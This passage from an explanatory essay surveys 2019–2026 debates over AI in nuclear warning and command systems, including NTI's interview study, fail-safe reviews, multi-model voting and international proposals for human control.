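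Some arms control advocates, including the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, also think AI could gain time if militaries apply it correctly. Agahi (2026), writing for the Center in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, adds that AI could improve how warning systems verify and present information.

Moniz could accept all of this, since he also thinks AI is good at finding small signals. But extra minutes protect a leader only if somebody uses them to check the warning against evidence the AI has not already interpreted. A suspicious missile track is harder to check than a false post, which a chatbot can compare with thousands of public sources. Very few independent sources are available for the missile track, and the worked example shows how much is lost if one system interprets them all.

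Singer makes a different objection, that leaders would never defer to a machine. He argued in AI Frontiers that politicians do not lack confidence in their own judgment and would not hand over the most important decision of their lives. Only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all of the time, so an elected leader who proposed it would risk removal. In China, the authority to launch belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission alone. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. (A secret nuclear project would probably not appear among published requests.)

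Singer is probably right that no president would knowingly obey a computer, but a president can reject a machine's advice and still believe its account of the facts. If the screen shows 200 incoming missiles, the decision to retaliate will feel like the president's own. Singer does not really disagree with Moniz about this. He thinks AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, miscalculation and weapons that leave less time to respond. He also warns that leaders under pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear.

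Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin reached a similar conclusion in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October. They warn that current AI could amplify the blind spots in human thinking, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. The danger of overload goes beyond Moniz's concern with incorrect data, because a president could miss the information that mattered even if everything on the screen were accurate.

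A government might also have a reason to remove the human on purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the public, published in full as *Delegating Destruction*. In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to its aid. Such a threat is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated the attack, and they were more willing to back down.

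Survey answers may not predict what a cabinet would do in a war, and Schwartz and Horowitz call such systems incredibly dangerous. Even so, their result weakens the assurance that no state would ever want one. It also makes the problem of false warnings worse, since an automated threat is convincing because nobody can stop it, not even an officer like Petrov who has noticed a mistake.

Lin's own answer is to separate low-risk uses of AI from high-risk ones. In his 2025 article he considers a use less risky if:

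- mistakes would have small consequences;
- companies already use AI for something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
- there is a clear way to tell whether the output was right;
- the rest of the system can work without the AI;
- some independent safeguard can limit the damage from a failure.

Predicting which missile parts need replacing meets most of these conditions, but interpreting a missile warning fails the most important ones. The consequences could be catastrophic, there is almost no time for review, and nobody may know for certain whether the warning was right until the missiles land or fail to appear. A warning system could still meet the last two conditions if analysts remained able to read each sensor without the AI.

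The case of the Chinese ship shows where this sorting can go wrong. Helping an analyst write a report looks low-risk until commanders act on the report. Reviewers would have to assess the task the AI was built for and also trace its output to everyone who might rely on it.

Lin doubts that governments could agree on limits to military AI, because inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is actually running. He therefore expects more from states restraining their own military use of AI. Fail-safe reviews are based on the same idea, and his list gives reviewers some of the questions about AI that Moniz and NTI's proposals had left out.

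## Late 2025 and 2026: NTI looks beyond the launch decision

NTI's staff interviewed 32 people, including Lin and Moniz, for a study published in November 2025, the month Moniz stepped down as chief executive. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) focused on the commercial technology around nuclear systems, such as phones, data brokers, satellite networks, drones and chatbots, rather than the AI inside them. They examined how an adversary could use this technology against nuclear forces, and how governments could use it to prevent a nuclear war.

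Moniz is not an author of the study. It thanks him as a co-chair of NTI, along with Nunn and Turner, and its appendix lists him as an interviewee under his old title. It quotes most interviewees without naming them, so readers cannot tell which ideas, if any, were his.

The interviews followed six questions:

- Which risks from the combination of AI and other new technologies make nuclear use more likely?
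- Which opportunities do these technologies offer for preventing it?
- In what ways could the combination make nuclear use more or less likely?
- How far are the people responsible considering the effects on nuclear forces, doctrine and policy?
- What deserves more attention, in the United States and elsewhere?
- Who should invest in what, and who should write which rules?

Shaw and colleagues did not seek a consensus. They grouped the most frequent answers into three risks and three opportunities.

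Interviews like these can reveal dangers that planners have missed, but not how likely those dangers are. The authors write that "several" or "multiple" interviewees held a view, without giving numbers. Nearly all the interviewees worked at American institutions, and some had close ties to NTI. Browne is its vice chair, Hruby co-wrote its 2021 paper, and the investor Ray Rothrock helped pay for the study.

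Like Hruby and Miller, the authors think a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient. Their own reason is that new technologies can make the human's information unreliable. Because this idea came from earlier conversations in NTI's Science and Technology Advisory Group, and the authors set out to find risks that the human-in-the-loop rule does not address, the interviews illustrate the claim but do not test it.

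### Attacks on the president and the crews

In the scenario Moniz described in 2019, an intruder had to break into a closely guarded command system. But as one interviewee pointed out, "You don't have to touch a system to attack it." An adversary could target the other information a president sees and hears, using forged video of a trusted adviser, social media campaigns, or cyberattacks on the organizations that supply information.

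Shaw and colleagues write that an adversary might want to provoke retaliation for an attack that never happened, make the president doubt a real warning, or make the president doubt that US forces were able and loyal enough to respond. Moniz's argument concerns the first of these aims. The other two could lead a president to hold back when an attack was real.

A forged video would probably have little effect during the warning conference, when officers brief the president directly. It could do more harm in the days before, because a president who had spent a week looking at forged evidence of Russian preparations would be more likely to believe a false alarm.

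AI could also mislead a president without an adversary's involvement. One interviewee worried that chatbot-written briefings would look so detailed and polished that a president would assume the staff had already thought hard about them.

The study's other concern is the people who operate the weapons. Their phones, apps and purchases leave a trail of data, which Shaw and colleagues call digital exhaust, and data brokers sell some of it. An adversary could use AI to work out from this data who serves at a missile base and what might upset, tempt or frighten each person, and then send each one tailored messages. The military screens its crews for poor judgment and susceptibility to blackmail, but Shaw and colleagues argue that this screening treats a person's weaknesses as independent of anything an enemy does. One interviewee imagined a campaign, prepared over years, that would cut a country's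 ability to retaliate by 10% or more on the day the attacker activated it.

Nobody has demonstrated an attack like that on nuclear crews. The paper's nearest example is a Ukrainian missile strike on New Year's Day 2023 that killed 89 Russian soldiers, whose phone use had given away their position, according to the Russian government. The strike is good evidence that phones reveal where soldiers are, but manipulating hundreds of trained officers at once would be much harder.

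### New paths to escalation

The second risk is that a conventional attack could turn into a nuclear crisis. On 1 June 2025, after the interviews had ended, Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases with drones launched from trucks parked nearby, and reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But as more conventional weapons become able to reach nuclear forces, a government will find it harder to tell from a warning whether an enemy is trying to disarm it.

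Command systems can create the same confusion. In July 2026, a speaker for the Arms Control Association warned in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* about the Pentagon's plans to integrate nuclear and conventional command networks. If an enemy attacked the network to disrupt a conventional operation, Washington might conclude that its nuclear arsenal was in danger.

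The third risk, which has little to do with NC3, is that AI could help states or terrorists find uranium enrichment methods that are easier to hide.

### Better warnings, if the models differ

Interviewees often mentioned more reliable warning, with fewer false alarms, as a benefit. Like Hruby and Miller, Shaw and colleagues note that developers would need artificial training data. They suggest standards for producing and checking these data, which could also give rival governments something to negotiate about.

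Their main protection against AI errors is a "multi-model rule", under which several distinct models vote on whether an attack is under way. How well this works depends on how different the models are. Suppose three models interpret the 10,000 ambiguous events a year registered by the hypothetical sensor in the earlier example. Each model mistakes 1 event in 10,000 for an attack, so a single model would raise about one false alarm a year. If an alarm requires two votes and the models' errors are independent, there will be a false alarm about once in 3,300 years. If a tenth of each model's errors also occur in the other two, perhaps because all three were trained on the same simulated attacks, there will be one about every ten years.

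The second opportunity is to make nuclear forces harder to disrupt. For example, the United States could replace a few large military satellites with many small ones, or plant fake profiles of missile officers in commercial databases to detect anyone who targeted them. The third opportunity is to use new sensors and cryptography to verify arms control agreements.

Shaw and colleagues recommend that Congress set up a commission on nuclear security innovation, modeled on the AI commission that Schmidt chaired, and instruct it to examine the weaknesses of networks and of the people who run them. They also recommend that the U.S. government create new organizations to bring commercial technology into nuclear security quickly, including one modeled on the Space Development Agency.

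The commission could publish a final report, as Schmidt's commission did and the completed US fail-safe review has not. The second recommendation is harder to reconcile with the study's warning that AI fails in unpredictable ways. Neither recommendation includes a test that a commercial product would have to pass before it entered a nuclear system, though Schmidt had observed that the old equipment was harder to hack.

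### The February 2026 statement

Moniz next took a public position in February 2026, when he co-convened an appeal by five organizations, including NTI and the Grandview Institution, a Chinese think tank. *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), as the European Leadership Network titled the appeal, warned that the risk of nuclear use could increase if AI were built into attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making, which all precede a launch order. Earlier statements that Moniz signed had linked AI to shorter decision time and greater nuclear risk but had not specified where in the system the danger lay.

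Moniz made his clearest known 2026 statement on the subject jointly with dozens of others. He may have said more in his own words on a podcast that the EFI Foundation lists for that year.

The signatories were more cautious about fail-safe reviews than the Euro-Atlantic group had been a year earlier. The new appeal asks nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards, and says the process "could include" reviews. The softer wording may have helped attract a wider range of signatories, including a former commander of India's nuclear forces, a former Pakistani army chief and two Chinese experts.

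The signatories wrote that dialogues with nuclear-armed states in 2024 and 2025 had informed their appeal, but they listed no findings. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) says officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan took part in its workshops. The clearest reported result is still the agreement in Beijing that reviews had become more urgent. NTI does not list Russia, although Russian leaders receive automated warnings directly.

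The appeal also asked the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to consider a joint statement supporting fail-safe at that spring's Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. They apparently did not issue one. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) mentions only a statement by the United States, France and Britain, which called for talks on stability among all five countries and for "concrete risk reduction measures". China had already said it had no interest in the multilateral talks Washington was proposing.

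The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, mainly because the United States and Iran could not settle on language about Iran's nuclear program. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear powers did cooperate to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. InDepthNews reported that a passage on AI in nuclear command and control was also dropped, and that only Russia had opposed it in earlier drafts. If that is right, four of the five powers could have accepted some common language on AI.

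### Williams's case for reviews that cover AI

Isabelle Williams, a senior director at NTI and co-author of the November study, returned to fail-safe reviews on 17 September 2026 in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. She argued that the debate about who makes the launch decision is too narrow, because AI can also affect a nuclear decision through intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. Like Schmidt, she questioned what human control means when leaders need AI to keep up with events.

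Six days earlier, Shanahan (2026) had made a similar point in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*. He said the most serious risks might come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", rather than from AI having direct authority over the weapons.

Williams calls the role of AI in nuclear operations an emerging reality, but her wartime examples, Ukraine and Iran, are conventional conflicts. Agahi describes US early warning as only semi-automated. The case for a broader review is strongest for conventional and intelligence systems whose output can reach a president, because militaries already use AI in them.

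Williams thinks AI may invalidate three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can adequately test new technology. She also wants governments to find out where they are using AI and what weaknesses it creates. Reviewers would therefore have to start by listing those uses, and they would need to examine each assumption in a different way.

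Engineers can check the rules in a conventional program against its specification. A machine-learning model's behavior comes from its training data, so reviewers would also have to test it on misleading inputs, such as a reconstruction of the sunlight that triggered Oko's false alarm in 1983. To test whether human judgment still affects the decision, they could run exercises in which the AI is deliberately wrong and record how many officers notice in time.

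The assumption about testing is the hardest to replace because the failures that matter are rare. If a warning system ran for 30 years without a false alarm, statisticians could be 95% confident only that its false alarm rate was below about one every ten years. *When the world's at stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, proposes that states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, as regulators do for accidents in civil nuclear safety. A numerical limit would be more demanding than a promise to keep a human in the loop. But confirming a limit of one failure in 10,000 years by observation alone would take about 30,000 years without a failure. Reviewers would have to estimate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts, and they have little data on how often a president or a new AI model makes a mistake.

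### Secrecy, verification and software updates

Governments have good reason to keep the results of a review secret, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. But secrecy poses a particular problem for reviews of AI. Williams says that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI, and that the people who build it generally do not understand nuclear operations. A closed review could easily lack one kind of expertise, and outsiders could not point out what it had missed. Governments could reduce this problem by publishing their questions and test methods while keeping the results classified.

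A state also cannot check whether a rival's review was thorough, or whether it took place at all. NTI and its partners count the lack of verification as an advantage, and they are right about safety, because if Russian engineers repair a fault that could cause a false warning, Americans are safer even if they never hear about it. But an unverified review does little to reassure a rival, and a government could announce one and change nothing. The November study mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods of proving a fact without revealing the underlying details. They might show that a rival's forces had not moved to a higher alert, but they would not show that its review was thorough.

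Software updates are a more basic difficulty. A missile stays much the same for decades, while an AI model can behave differently after one round of retraining. Even if the United States reviewed its systems every two years, software updated monthly would go through about 24 versions between reviews. Officials could freeze the software, but it would gradually become worse at recognizing new missiles and methods of attack. It would probably be better to test every update before installing it and use the periodic review to examine the people who do the testing.

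### Promises and agreements between states

The UN General Assembly took a more public approach in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution of 1 December. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies explaining how they would do this, and put the subject on its 2026 agenda. The resolution covers the whole system, so it is broader than the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on.

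A published policy and a fail-safe review would work best together. A state could comply by publishing a policy without ever testing whether its officers would notice a false assessment. The review could test that, but the public might learn nothing from it.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but resolutions of this kind do not bind states. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026). The United States and Russia voted against it, the Arms Control Association reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

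In November 2026, Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* argued for turning the principle of human control into operational safeguards through cooperative security agreements. Its aim is close to Williams's, but a country can begin her reviews without first reaching an agreement with another. Such agreements would also face the verification problem that Lin raised.

New START expired in February 2026 with no successor, but Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear systems may have better prospects than other nuclear agreements. Perry World House has started a project to find measures that China and the United States might both accept.

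SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) proposes the modest step of having nuclear-armed states jointly identify which features of AI systems they find destabilizing. They might agree, for example, that no single model should interpret both satellite and radar data. Each state could then check for such a model in its own fail-safe review, without letting foreign inspectors see its software.
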